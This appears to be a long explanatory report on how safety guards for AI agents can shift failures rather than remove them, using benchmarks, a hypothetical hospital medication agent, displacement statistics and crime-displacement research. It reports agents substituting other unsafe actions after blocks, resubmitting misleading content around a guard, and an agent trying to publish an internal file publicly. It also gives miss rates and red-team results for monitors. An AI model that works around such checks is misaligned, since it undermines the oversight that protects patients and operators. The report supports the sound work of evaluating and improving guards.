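Hong and colleagues also found improvements with their rules. With GPT-5, success rose from 68% to 70% for the airline agent, from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical-records agent. The last two increases are unlikely to be due to chance. But the medical agent had scored 64% with the benchmark's original, more general tools and no guard, so part of its improvement just reversed the drop that occurred when the researchers changed the tools. In *LEANGUARD*, by contrast, the rules slightly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed.

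In GuardianAgentBench, Naik and colleagues tested six models on 580 tasks under three conditions: no defence, safety instructions in the prompt, and a guard. The guard checked for wrong or missing inputs, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. The researchers describe these checks as rule-based, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried them out, so the results provide little evidence about enumerated rules. The guard raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model, while the instructions changed them by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

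The researchers also reported how results on individual tasks changed for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. With the guard, the agent passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed and failed two of the 429 it had passed. It might have passed some of the 30 on a second try without a guard, but if chance explained most of them, more of the 429 should have failed. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the tasks and judged the results, so the guard may have steered agents toward what the judge preferred. However, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 56 of 60 cases.

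The researchers sorted failures into types only for the unguarded agents, so we can't tell from their results whether the guard changed the mix of failures. Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.5 made the right tool calls in 81.8% of tasks, but it both made the right calls and gave a correct reply in only 73.7%. So in about 8% of tasks, it took the right actions but told the user something wrong. Comparing this figure with and without the guard would be an easy way to look for displacement.

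### Attempted and completed violations

A guard can stop every forbidden action while the agent keeps trying. Testers should therefore count attempted violations (calls that would break a rule) separately from completed ones (those that ran). If the guards at two hospitals stop every overdose, but the first blocks 50 a week and the second blocks one, the first hospital is relying on its guard far more.

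In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) built a test around this distinction. Two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, handled requests to transfer money under three conditions: without tools, with tools that let policy violations go through, and with tools that blocked them. The policy limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it attempted or completed violations in up to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was worded.

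For requests that required some arithmetic, the researchers report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases when the tools blocked them, and completed them in 41% when the tools did not. They conclude that blocking hid about half of the unsafe attempts. But the 41% comes from runs where nothing was blocked, so blocking can't explain the gap. The 100 runs may instead combine 50 from each condition. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs under each condition, it would have attempted 82 out of 100 and completed the 41 that were not blocked. Its behavior would then be the same under both conditions, and the gap would exist only because blocked transfers did not go through.

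The number of attempted violations that a guard records also depends on its rules. In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. Without tools, the model refused because of the limit. With tools that let violations through, it made two transfers of $1,000. A guard that checked only the size of each transfer would have recorded no attempted violation, although the agent had broken the policy.

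*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) looked directly for substitution, where an agent responds to a blocked call by making a different unsafe one. It tested four models on 400 scenarios, with safety labels that three people agreed on. Agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs without a guard, and in 7.1% when a model-based check reviewed each call and let the agent revise its plan after a block. Task completion stayed about the same (70.2% and 71.3%). In 31 revisions, no agent switched to a different unsafe call.

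This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Even if agents switched to another unsafe call 9% of the time, a sample of 31 would contain no examples about one time in 20. The researchers also developed the guard they were testing. The guard let most of the unsafe calls through, so the agents often had no block to respond to.

### Guarded agents in medical records

Hong and colleagues took their medical tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which agents look up results and order tests and drugs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that the original version never carries out the agent's orders. It only checks that a request is readable, then tells the agent that the request succeeded. Testers who rely on that version can't see whether an agent has created a duplicate order in the record.

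Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, adapted these tasks so that the orders took effect, then checked the record at the end of each run. They also made the tools fail on purpose, for example by returning another patient's results or by timing out and leaving it unclear whether an order had gone through. Their guard, which sits between the agent and the tools, checks results against the official record. After a timeout, it checks whether the order went through before sending it again. The guard therefore repairs actions more than it blocks them, but the comparison includes runs without the guard and counts every forbidden change to the record.

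The guard worked as intended. None of the nine setups using it created a duplicate order in 60 tests each, all with a timeout after the order had gone through. Automatically repeating the order is much worse than having no guard. One model, Qwen3-8B, created five duplicates without a guard and 51 with automatic retries.

The table gives the broader results for five of the setups. A run is a safe success if the answer is right, the agent made the required changes, and nothing forbidden happened to the record. The last two columns cover only the 202 tests in which the agent had to change something.

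| Model | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, guard | Unsafe records, no guard | Unsafe records, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Safe success rose for all five models, but Llama and Phi also made more unsafe changes. Neither had created duplicates after a timeout without the guard, so the guard had none to prevent. The exposure effect may explain the increase, though the study did not test this. With the guard, a weak agent that would have stalled on a faulty tool can get far enough to write an order, and then write the wrong one. A hospital that looked only at safe success would have missed the increase in unsafe changes.

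Fewer unsafe changes can also mean that an agent is doing less. On another set of tasks, the guard reduced Qwen3.5's unsafe records from 12 to zero, but successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. The researchers traced this drop to the guard's error messages. When the agent made a badly formed request, the guard replaced the tool's detailed explanation with a general statement that verification had failed, so the agent repeated the same request and never wrote the order. On the same tasks, another model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved from 519 successful runs to 726 with the guard, and its unsafe records fell from 62 to zero.

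These models are all small, and the researchers deliberately made the tools unreliable. The radiology study by Eminovic and colleagues is a better guide to current agents, although its agents wrote summaries and follow-up records, not drug orders. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked through 48 invented cases, most of which also had a version with a misleading document. Eminovic and colleagues compared ordinary access permissions, the same permissions plus 11 rules, and both of these plus a model-based check.

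| | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and model-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Blocked actions | n/a | 196 | 595 |
| Blocks that were unnecessary | n/a | 64% | 68% |

The drop with both safeguards (6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 9.5) probably isn't due to chance, but the drop with rules alone could be. Most blocks stopped correct actions. The agents could revise a blocked action twice, and the researchers detected no fall in task success. A real hospital might lose more time to these blocks, particularly if staff had to deal with them.

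The guard correctly blocked at least one action in 170 runs, but 41 of those runs (24%) still ended with a serious error in the record. In some of them, the agent removed only the statement that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest, including the misleading content. The rules mostly checked where a statement came from and whether it was current, and could not detect that a plausible outside report was wrong.

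The scoring program sorted violations into eight types, whether or not a rule covered them, as a test for displacement requires. But the paper's breakdown by type combines all three arms, so it doesn't show whether any type became more common with the guard. The researchers have published the results of every run, so anyone could make that comparison.

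## Calculating how much failure has moved

Once testers have counted every failure in both arms, they can compare the failures that a guard removed with those it added. Suppose the hospital extends its test of the medication agent to 1,000 tasks, runs each task once without the guard and once with it, and finds no more than one failure in any run. Covered failures fall from 60 to 10, and uncovered failures rise from 40 to 52. The uncovered share rises from 40% to 84%, but share shift alone would have raised it to 80% even if uncovered failures had stayed at 40. The hospital therefore needs a measure that does not depend on the share.

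### The displacement ratio

Let c₀ and u₀ be the rates of covered and uncovered failures without the guard, and c₁ and u₁ the rates with it. The displacement ratio, D, is the rise in uncovered failures divided by the fall in covered ones:

D = (u₁ − u₀) / (c₀ − c₁)

For the medication agent, D = (52 − 40) / (60 − 10) = 12/50 = 0.24. For every 100 covered failures that the guard removes, about 24 uncovered ones appear. The net reduction in failures is

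(c₀ − c₁)(1 − D) = 50 × 0.76 = 38

so the total falls from 100 to 62. The table shows what D would be if the guard still removed 50 covered failures but uncovered failures ended up at other levels.

| Uncovered failures with the guard | D | Total failures | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −0.10 | 45 | Uncovered failures fell too |
| 40 | 0 | 50 | No displacement |
| 52 | 0.24 | 62 | Displacement cancels part of the gain |
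| 90 | 1 | 100 | Displacement cancels the whole gain |
| 100 | 1.20 | 110 | The agent fails more often with the guard |

D can be negative, for example if a blocked dose prompts the agent to reread the chart and correct a wrong schedule as well.

These meanings hold only if covered failures fell. If a faulty rule raised covered failures from 10 to 14 while uncovered failures rose from 40 to 50, D would be 10/(−4) = −2.5, which looks like a large bonus even though both kinds of failure became more common.

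D is also unusable when the fall in covered failures is small compared with its margin of error. If covered failures fell from 12 to 8 in 1,000 tasks and uncovered ones rose from 40 to 44, D would be 1, which would suggest that the guard achieved nothing. But the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 4 runs from about −5 to 13, so the true fall could be close to zero, making D very large, or negative, reversing its sign. Testers should then report the two changes without D.

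### Tracing the 12 extra failures

D doesn't show whether the guard caused the extra failures, or how. To find out, reviewers have to read the traces, the step-by-step records of each run. Because every task ran in both arms, they can start with the tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose the agent made an uncovered failure in both arms on 32 tasks, only without the guard on eight, and only with the guard on 20.

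The reviewers read the 20 guarded runs and find that in eight, the guard did nothing that could have led to the failure. Those eight failures probably come from the agent's ordinary inconsistency, which would also explain the eight tasks that had the opposite result. (Real figures would seldom match exactly.) The reviewers sort the other 12 runs as follows.

| Label | Failures | What the trace shows | How to check |
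|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 7 | After a block, the agent writes a different wrong order for the same request | Continue the run from the same point without the block, and see whether the wrong order becomes rarer |
| Exposure effect | 3 | The unguarded run ended at a covered failure, while the guarded run went on and failed at a later part of the task | Start both arms at the later part, and see whether the mistake is equally common |
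| Guard-created failure | 2 | The agent proposed a correct order, and the guard changed it to a wrong one | Compare the proposed order with the one that took effect |

The exposure effect can occur even though testers let runs continue after an error, because some errors end a run by themselves. For example, after a tenfold overdose, the record system might lock the patient's file until a pharmacist reviews it, so the unguarded agent would never reach the next drug on its list.

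Some traces will be ambiguous. If the agent gets a schedule wrong ten steps after a block, the block may not be the cause. Testers can continue the saved run 20 times with the block and 20 times without it. If the wrong schedule appears 12 times with the block and three times without, the block is probably a cause. If it appears five times with the block and four times without, the failure is probably one of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

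The three exposure failures belong in D because three patients would still get a wrong order. But they aren't evidence that blocks make the agent behave worse, so a hospital that wants to know how the agent reacts to the guard should also report D without them, which is 9/50 = 0.18.

### Weighing failures by harm

Every failure has equal weight in the net reduction of 38. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists decide that an uncovered failure, such as an order for the wrong patient, does three times as much harm on average as a covered one. Without the guard, total harm is 60 + (3 × 40) = 180. With it, total harm is 10 + (3 × 52) = 166. The guard therefore reduces harm by only about 8%, even though it reduces the number of failures by 38%.

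The weighted displacement ratio is the added harm divided by the harm removed, or (3 × 12)/50 = 0.72. The guard stops reducing total harm when the weight reaches 50/12, or about 4.2, which is 1/D. At a weight of 5, harm would rise from 260 to 270. If some of the pharmacists would choose a weight of 3 and others 5, they disagree about whether the guard helps, and more testing won't settle that.

It is also better to weight each failure separately, because a single weight for all uncovered failures can mislead if the extra failures are less or more severe than the rest. Suppose the seven substitutions are wrong schedules with a weight of 2, the three exposure failures have a weight of 3, and the two guard-created failures are slight underdoses with a weight of 1. The guard then adds 14 + 9 + 2 = 25 units of harm instead of 36, and the weighted ratio falls to 0.5.

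### Keeping lost work separate

A guard can get a better D by blocking too much. If a guard blocked every order, no patient would get a drug, but the guard would stop all 60 covered failures and every uncovered failure except the orders the agent never wrote. If there were 15 of those, D would be (15 − 40)/60, or about −0.42, which is better than any row in the first table.

Testers therefore need to count lost work separately. If work was lost 30 times in the 1,000 tasks, the hospital would report 38 fewer failures and 30 pieces of lost work. Combining the two figures would require judging how bad a missing order is, and it may mean a late vitamin or a missed antibiotic. As with *AgentGuard*'s results, people with different priorities could reach different conclusions from the same figures.

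*LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of guards for business agents, uses a similar separation. It reports the share of risky runs in which the guard fails to stop or correct the violation. It also reports how often the guard needlessly blocks, rewrites or escalates something in harmless runs that closely match the risky ones, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completes. A guard that blocked everything would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the other two.

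### Could the rise be chance?

The agent is inconsistent and the 1,000 tasks are only a sample of the work it will meet, so uncovered failures could have risen from 40 to 52 by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate this for tests of language models. For two separate sets of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between two failure rates is

√[u₀(1 − u₀)/*n* + u₁(1 − u₁)/*n*]

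With failure rates of 0.040 and 0.052 and 1,000 tasks per arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.0094, or 9.4 failures per 1,000 tasks. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rise. The same method gives intervals for the other results.

| Result per 1,000 tasks | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in uncovered failures | 12 | −6 to 30 |
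| Fall in covered failures | 50 | 34 to 66 |
| Fall in total failures | 38 | 14 to 62 |
| Fall in harm, if an uncovered failure weighs 3 | 14 | −43 to 71 |

If the guard had no effect on uncovered failures, a difference of at least 12 in either direction would still occur about one time in five, so the hospital can't tell whether the guard displaced any failures. It can be confident that total failures fell, because the first interval lies entirely below the second. But the last row shows that harm may not have fallen.

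D could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. Calculating this interval requires the bootstrap because D is a ratio. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but useful for more complicated estimates.

How many tasks would be enough? Testers usually choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of tasks per arm is then roughly

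(1.96 + 0.84)² × [u₀(1 − u₀) + u₁(1 − u₁)] / (u₁ − u₀)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 40 to 52 takes about 4,800 tasks per arm. Smaller effects require many more tasks, and a rise from 40 to 46 would take almost 18,000 per arm.

### How pairing helps

These calculations treat the two arms as if they used different tasks. When both arms use the same tasks, a hard task tends to cause failures in both, and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Only tasks whose outcomes differ between the arms matter, and the medication agent's test had 28 of these, eight in one direction and 20 in the other. The standard error of the rise is then roughly the square root of 28, or 5.3, instead of 9.4.

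Every row of the table has 40 uncovered failures without the guard and 52 with it, but the gain varies with how often the agent fails the same tasks in both arms.

| Tasks failed in both arms | Only without the guard | Only with the guard | 95% confidence interval for the rise | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 50 | −6 to 30 | 4,800 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | −2 to 26 | 2,800 |
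| 32 | 8 | 20 | 2 to 22 | 1,500 |

If failures were unrelated to the task, only about two tasks would fail in both arms, and pairing would not help. In the last row, which matches the traces above, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital can't know the overlap in advance, so it should run a small trial first and use the result to choose its sample size.

Running each task several times also reduces the variance (the square of the standard error). In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. Even with unlimited runs, the cut would not exceed two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

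Testers should treat closely related tasks, such as ten requests about the same invented patient, like repeated runs of one task, averaging the results in each group and using the averages as the data. When Miller corrected for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations were 40–60% too small.

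Miller advises testers not to try to reduce the noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, unless they plan to use the agent at that setting. Lowering the temperature changes the behaviour they are trying to measure, and it can also make the noise worse. In one of Miller's examples, a model whose answers to many true-or-false questions had varied from run to run became always right or always wrong on each one, which tripled the variance between questions.

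Sorting failures by type also makes false alarms more likely. If testers look for a rise in each of ten unrelated types, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they have about a 40% chance of at least one. When *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, corrected a public ranking for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant.

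### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a similar problem. If the police crack down on burglary in one neighbourhood, burglars may move to the next one. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to measure this. It uses crime counts from three places: the target area (A), a surrounding "buffer" area to which crime might move (B), and a control area that the project doesn't affect (C). With 0 for the period before the project and 1 for the period after it started, the formula is

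WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control area's count removes changes that affected the whole region. If the project works, the denominator is negative. If crime also falls in the buffer, the numerator is negative too and the WDQ is positive, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. If crime rises in the buffer, the WDQ is negative, which indicates displacement. The WDQ's sign is therefore the opposite of D's. If the control count stayed constant, the medication agent's figures would give a WDQ of 12/(−50) = −0.24.

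The cut-off points are the same apart from the sign. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, by Ratcliffe and Breen, reproduces Bowers and Johnson's guide to the WDQ, in which a value near −1 means no net benefit and a value below −1 means the project was worse than doing nothing.

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for the police, applies the formula to a project in Lancashire, England, that included better lighting and fencing, stricter enforcement and work with young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The formula gives (0.494 − 0.578)/(0.346 − 0.672), or about 0.26, so the benefit in the buffer was about a quarter as large as the benefit in the target area. The guide prints 0.411, which doesn't follow from its own counts. It also estimates the total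 effect at about 131 fewer crimes than expected from the control area's trend.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or less rewarding. It found that displacement was the exception, though many people assume that crime prevention just moves crime elsewhere. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement, according to Guerette's guide, which gives the results by type.

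| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement to other places was smaller on average than the direct benefit in the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of projects covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

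The percentages are shares of findings, not of crimes, so 26% doesn't mean that 26% of prevented crimes moved. Many of the evaluations also had weak designs. They may have missed some displacement, as Guerette acknowledges, because offenders can move to another police district or switch to crimes that victims seldom report.

### What carries over to agents

Both measures make sense only if the intervention reduced the problem it targeted. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a project only if crime fell in the target area, and the same condition applies to D.

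Ratcliffe and Breen warn that a buffer that is too large takes in crimes unrelated to the project. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, therefore measured two separate rings around each site, one from 0 to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. For an agent, the equivalent of the inner ring is the set of failures most like the blocked ones. Suppose all 12 extra failures were wrong schedules, which rose from 6 to 18. The confidence interval for that rise would be about 2 to 22 even without pairing, so the displacement would be detectable, although it was not detectable in the rise in total failures from 40 to 52. Testers have to choose the failure type before they see the results, or they will tend to pick whichever one rose by chance.

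Severity matters in both fields. Criminologists distinguish benign displacement, such as a shift from robbery to petty theft, from malign displacement, which leaves people worse off. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) concluded that confidence intervals could not be calculated for the WDQ, a ratio, and replaced it with a difference between crime counts, for which they could. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) then weighted the crimes by harm. For a guard, the corresponding figures are the net reductions in failures and harm, and a hospital should report these more prominently than D.

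The hospital needs a control area if it compares its live records from before and after it installed the guard, but not if it runs a test with two arms, because both arms face the same tasks under the same conditions. Suppose failures in wards without the guard rose from 100 to 110 over the same period, perhaps because patients were sicker. The WDQ for the guarded wards would be (52/110 − 40/100)/(10/110 − 60/100), or about −0.14 instead of −0.24, because some of the apparent displacement would have been part of a general trend. Bowers and Johnson point out that the result depends on which control area researchers choose, so the hospital would need control wards with similar patients and the same version of the agent.

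Testers can establish causes more easily than criminologists can, because the police usually can't tell whether a burglary in the next street was committed by someone the project deterred.

The reassuringly low rate of displacement in crime research doesn't carry over to AI agents. Guerette explains that offenders often give up because another crime would take more effort, more risk or skills they lack. A casual shoplifter, for example, is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket after the local one improves its security. A blocked agent faces few such obstacles because it already has the tools to write a different order. Guerette expects more displacement from career criminals and people with addictions, who have stronger reasons to continue, and a persistent agent may resemble them more than it resembles the shoplifter.

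Diffusion of benefits may also work differently for agents. Offenders sometimes avoid nearby streets because they don't know where a crackdown ends. An agent that has just been blocked might similarly become more careful for the rest of the task, but if it keeps no memory between tasks, that caution won't carry over to the next one.

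## Changing a guard that moves failures

The medication agent's test linked 12 extra failures to the guard: seven substitutions, three exposure failures and two guard-created failures. It also found 30 pieces of lost work. Each problem needs a different change, and every change has a drawback.

| Problem | Change to consider | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A rule about the outcome, or a safe route to the goal | The guard must predict the outcome, and the agent may overuse the safe route |
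| Exposure effect | A check later in the task | Earlier actions may already have taken effect |
| Guard-created failure | Repair or remove the rule | The rule may also prevent something rare and serious |
| Lost work | Narrow the rule, or let the agent ask a person | Exceptions leave gaps, and requests pile up |

By the pharmacists' weights, the substitutions cause 14 of the 25 units of added harm, so the hospital should start with them.

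### Matching the change to the cause

Suppose the guard blocked single large doses, and most of the substitutions were smaller doses ordered too many times a day. A limit on the total amount of the drug in 24 hours would block both kinds of order if both exceeded it.

Anthropic describes a similar case from its own offices, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The company's model-based check stopped it. A rule against sending internal files to any public destination would also cover the public sites that a rule naming only this one would miss.

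A rule about outcomes works only if the guard can tell what an action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a guard that first runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment, and judges it by what changed. In one case, a user asked for a command that updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. Anthropic's check had allowed this command. In the sandbox, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the guard blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. But a sandbox can't show what happens after someone reads an email or a patient takes a drug.

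The hospital could also let the agent hand unresolved requests to a pharmacist. The agent would then have less need to look for a way around the guard. But it might hand over every difficult order, and a busy pharmacist could start approving them out of habit.

Exposure failures need a different approach, because loosening the rule that let the run continue would remove the later error only by bringing back the original one. Instead, the hospital could compare all the agent's orders with the doctor's request at the end of the task, which would also reveal missing orders. This works because the medication agent's orders wait for a signature. An agent whose actions take effect immediately would need a check before each irreversible step, and each added check can block legitimate work.

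Correcting the maximum that was too low fixes the two failures the guard created, but the hospital should also stop the guard from rewriting doses. Otherwise, the next wrong maximum will cause the same kind of error. If the guard rejects the order instead, a wrong maximum causes lost work, which is easier to notice than a slight underdose.

Some rules are better removed, such as the airline baggage rule that was almost always wrong. Replaying old failures can help identify rules that no longer matter. But a rule against a rare, deadly mistake may block nothing for months and still be worth keeping. If the hospital doubts a rule that guards against minor errors, it can spend a few weeks logging the orders the rule would have blocked, without blocking them, and read those orders.

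The hospital could reduce lost work by narrowing the duplicate rule to allow the same painkiller both at fixed hours and on request, as long as the total stays below the daily maximum. But narrowing a rule often requires information that the guard doesn't have. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs with false alarms. Fifteen occurred because the user had authorized a recipient in free text, which the guard's list of permitted recipients didn't draw on. The other seven came from unclear policies. One airline's policy didn't cover what happens to bags already booked when a passenger moves from business class to economy. Someone would have to decide that before rewriting the rule could help.

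Alternatively, the guard can let a person decide. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025), from a nonprofit that rates the safety of American hospitals, recommends hard stops only for the few orders that are never right. It says that warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair of drugs in the Philadelphia trial, should trigger an alert but not a hard stop. Asking a person adds prompts, but continuing to block legitimate work is also risky. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false denials may turn the guard off or grant broader permissions.

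### Choosing another kind of guard

If the same problem keeps returning in new forms, the hospital may need a different kind of guard. Adding a rule is usually the easiest change, and a rule gives the same result every time. Rules suit a harm that can happen in only a few ways. For broader harms, the list of rules keeps growing, as it did in the programmer's repository, where the rule text tripled in six weeks.

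A list of permitted actions also stops harmful actions that nobody foresaw, but it can block most of an agent's legitimate work. In one of its tests, *LEANGUARD* let agents read a customer's own records and public data but change nothing. Attacks that directly gave the agent malicious instructions succeeded in 5.9% of runs, down from 57.9% without the guard, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tests, the guard blocked patient registration. In the phone company tests, tasks rarely required changing anything, so agents completed as many as before (about 75%), while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A short list of permitted actions is therefore best for an agent with a narrow job.

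Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever action it chooses. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, system files and administrator rights. Under the limits, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. The limits made seven of the tasks impossible.

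On the other 82 tasks, the agents rarely gave up early. They ran out of time more often (16.4% of runs, up from 12.0%) and produced more wrong solutions (15.5%, up from 12.8%). The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that almost all of the overhead came from workarounds. For example, an agent that could not download a tool would build it from source code. On one of these tasks, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%.

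Most of the drop in success was predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before isolating an agent, a hospital can check whether the usual way of doing each job would still work. The study measured how isolation affects task success, but not how much harm it prevents. Isolation can't stop an agent that is allowed to write orders from writing a wrong one.

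A model-based check can judge actions that no list describes, but its quality depends on the model. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compared several such guards. One blocked few harmless requests but missed more violations. Phi-4 blocked many legitimate requests, yet another guard missed fewer violations than it did. Blocking many requests therefore doesn't necessarily make a guard safer.

The medication agent could use all four approaches. It needs only a handful of functions, so a list of permitted functions would have few drawbacks, and isolation could keep it away from everything except patient records and the order queue. Rules could check doses. A model-based check could compare each order with the doctor's request and catch orders entered in the wrong patient's record.

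### Anthropic's two-stage check

The check that Anthropic described in March 2026 has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorized actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
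|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged, but also about 11% of the unauthorized ones. If ten of 10,000 actions were unauthorized, the second stage would prevent about 810 false blocks among those 10,000 and let through about one more unauthorized action.

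That may be a good trade for a programming agent, but not for an agent that orders dangerous drugs. A hospital could use both stages for routine orders and have a pharmacist review any high-risk order that the first stage flags.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Real examples are scarce because an agent has to attempt something unauthorized in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

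When the check blocks an action, it instructs Claude to look for a safer way and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and prompts the user for a decision, or ends the session if no user is present. Such limits matter because the risk adds up over repeated attempts, although a model that detects a danger once will usually detect it again. The limit of 20 should rarely interrupt harmless work, because at a false-block rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach it.

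### Retesting after every revision

In August, Anthropic reported the results of revising the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the check with invented attacks and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then changed the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

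On this hidden set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and hidden sets combined, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. To see the combined effect of the two changes, suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 hidden attacks.

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
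| Old version caught (880) | 862 | 18 |
| Old version missed (120) | 60 | 60 |

The revised guard would miss 78 attacks, down from 120, but those 78 would include 18 that the old version would have stopped. If those 18 were the most harmful attacks, the revision could have made the guard worse.

Developers therefore need a regression test, which reruns cases that the previous version handled correctly. They should read every case in the upper right cell before releasing the revision. A model-based check can give different answers to the same case, so they should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any revision.

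The test should also include harmless actions, because a revised check can catch more attacks just by blocking more of everything. Anthropic's account of the retest doesn't include a rate of false blocks. Some cases should stay hidden from the people who revise the guard, as Apollo's did, so that the test shows whether the revision works on new cases.

The hospital should also repeat the blocked-route test for the medication agent. A new rule on daily totals might stop the agent from ordering smaller doses too often, but it could lead the agent to order a related drug that the rule doesn't count.

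### Monitoring after release

A test can't include every situation in which a guard will be used, so the hospital should introduce each revision gradually and compare wards that have it with wards that don't. Anthropic first made its check the default on individual and team plans and left it optional for large organizations. A staged rollout like this limits the damage from a bad revision, but customers on different plans do different work, so differences in their results may have nothing to do with the check.

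A hospital can compare the two versions more fairly by choosing at random which wards switch first, as the Australian children's hospital did with electronic prescribing. The other wards keep using the old version while the new one only records what it would have blocked. The hospital should also decide beforehand which results would make it stop the switch, such as a set number of patients waiting too long for an urgent drug.

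Reviewers then need to read complete runs, including some in which the guard blocked nothing. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and the guard blocks something in 500 of them. Reviewers read 100 random runs with a block and 100 without, and find failures in 20 of the first group and three of the second. That suggests about 100 failures in the 500 runs with a block and 285 in the 9,500 without. Three failures are too few for a precise estimate, but most failures probably occur in runs with no block in the guard's log.

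Reviewers should also record severity. When Anthropic reviewed real sessions, it used a model to rate the harm from 0, for something easily undone, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. A separate score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The hospital could use a similar score to distinguish an overdose the doctor requested from one the agent chose.

Override logs can show which rules to revise. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* used a hospital's overrides to propose refining 14 alerts and switching off four. Its authors expected these changes to eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts.

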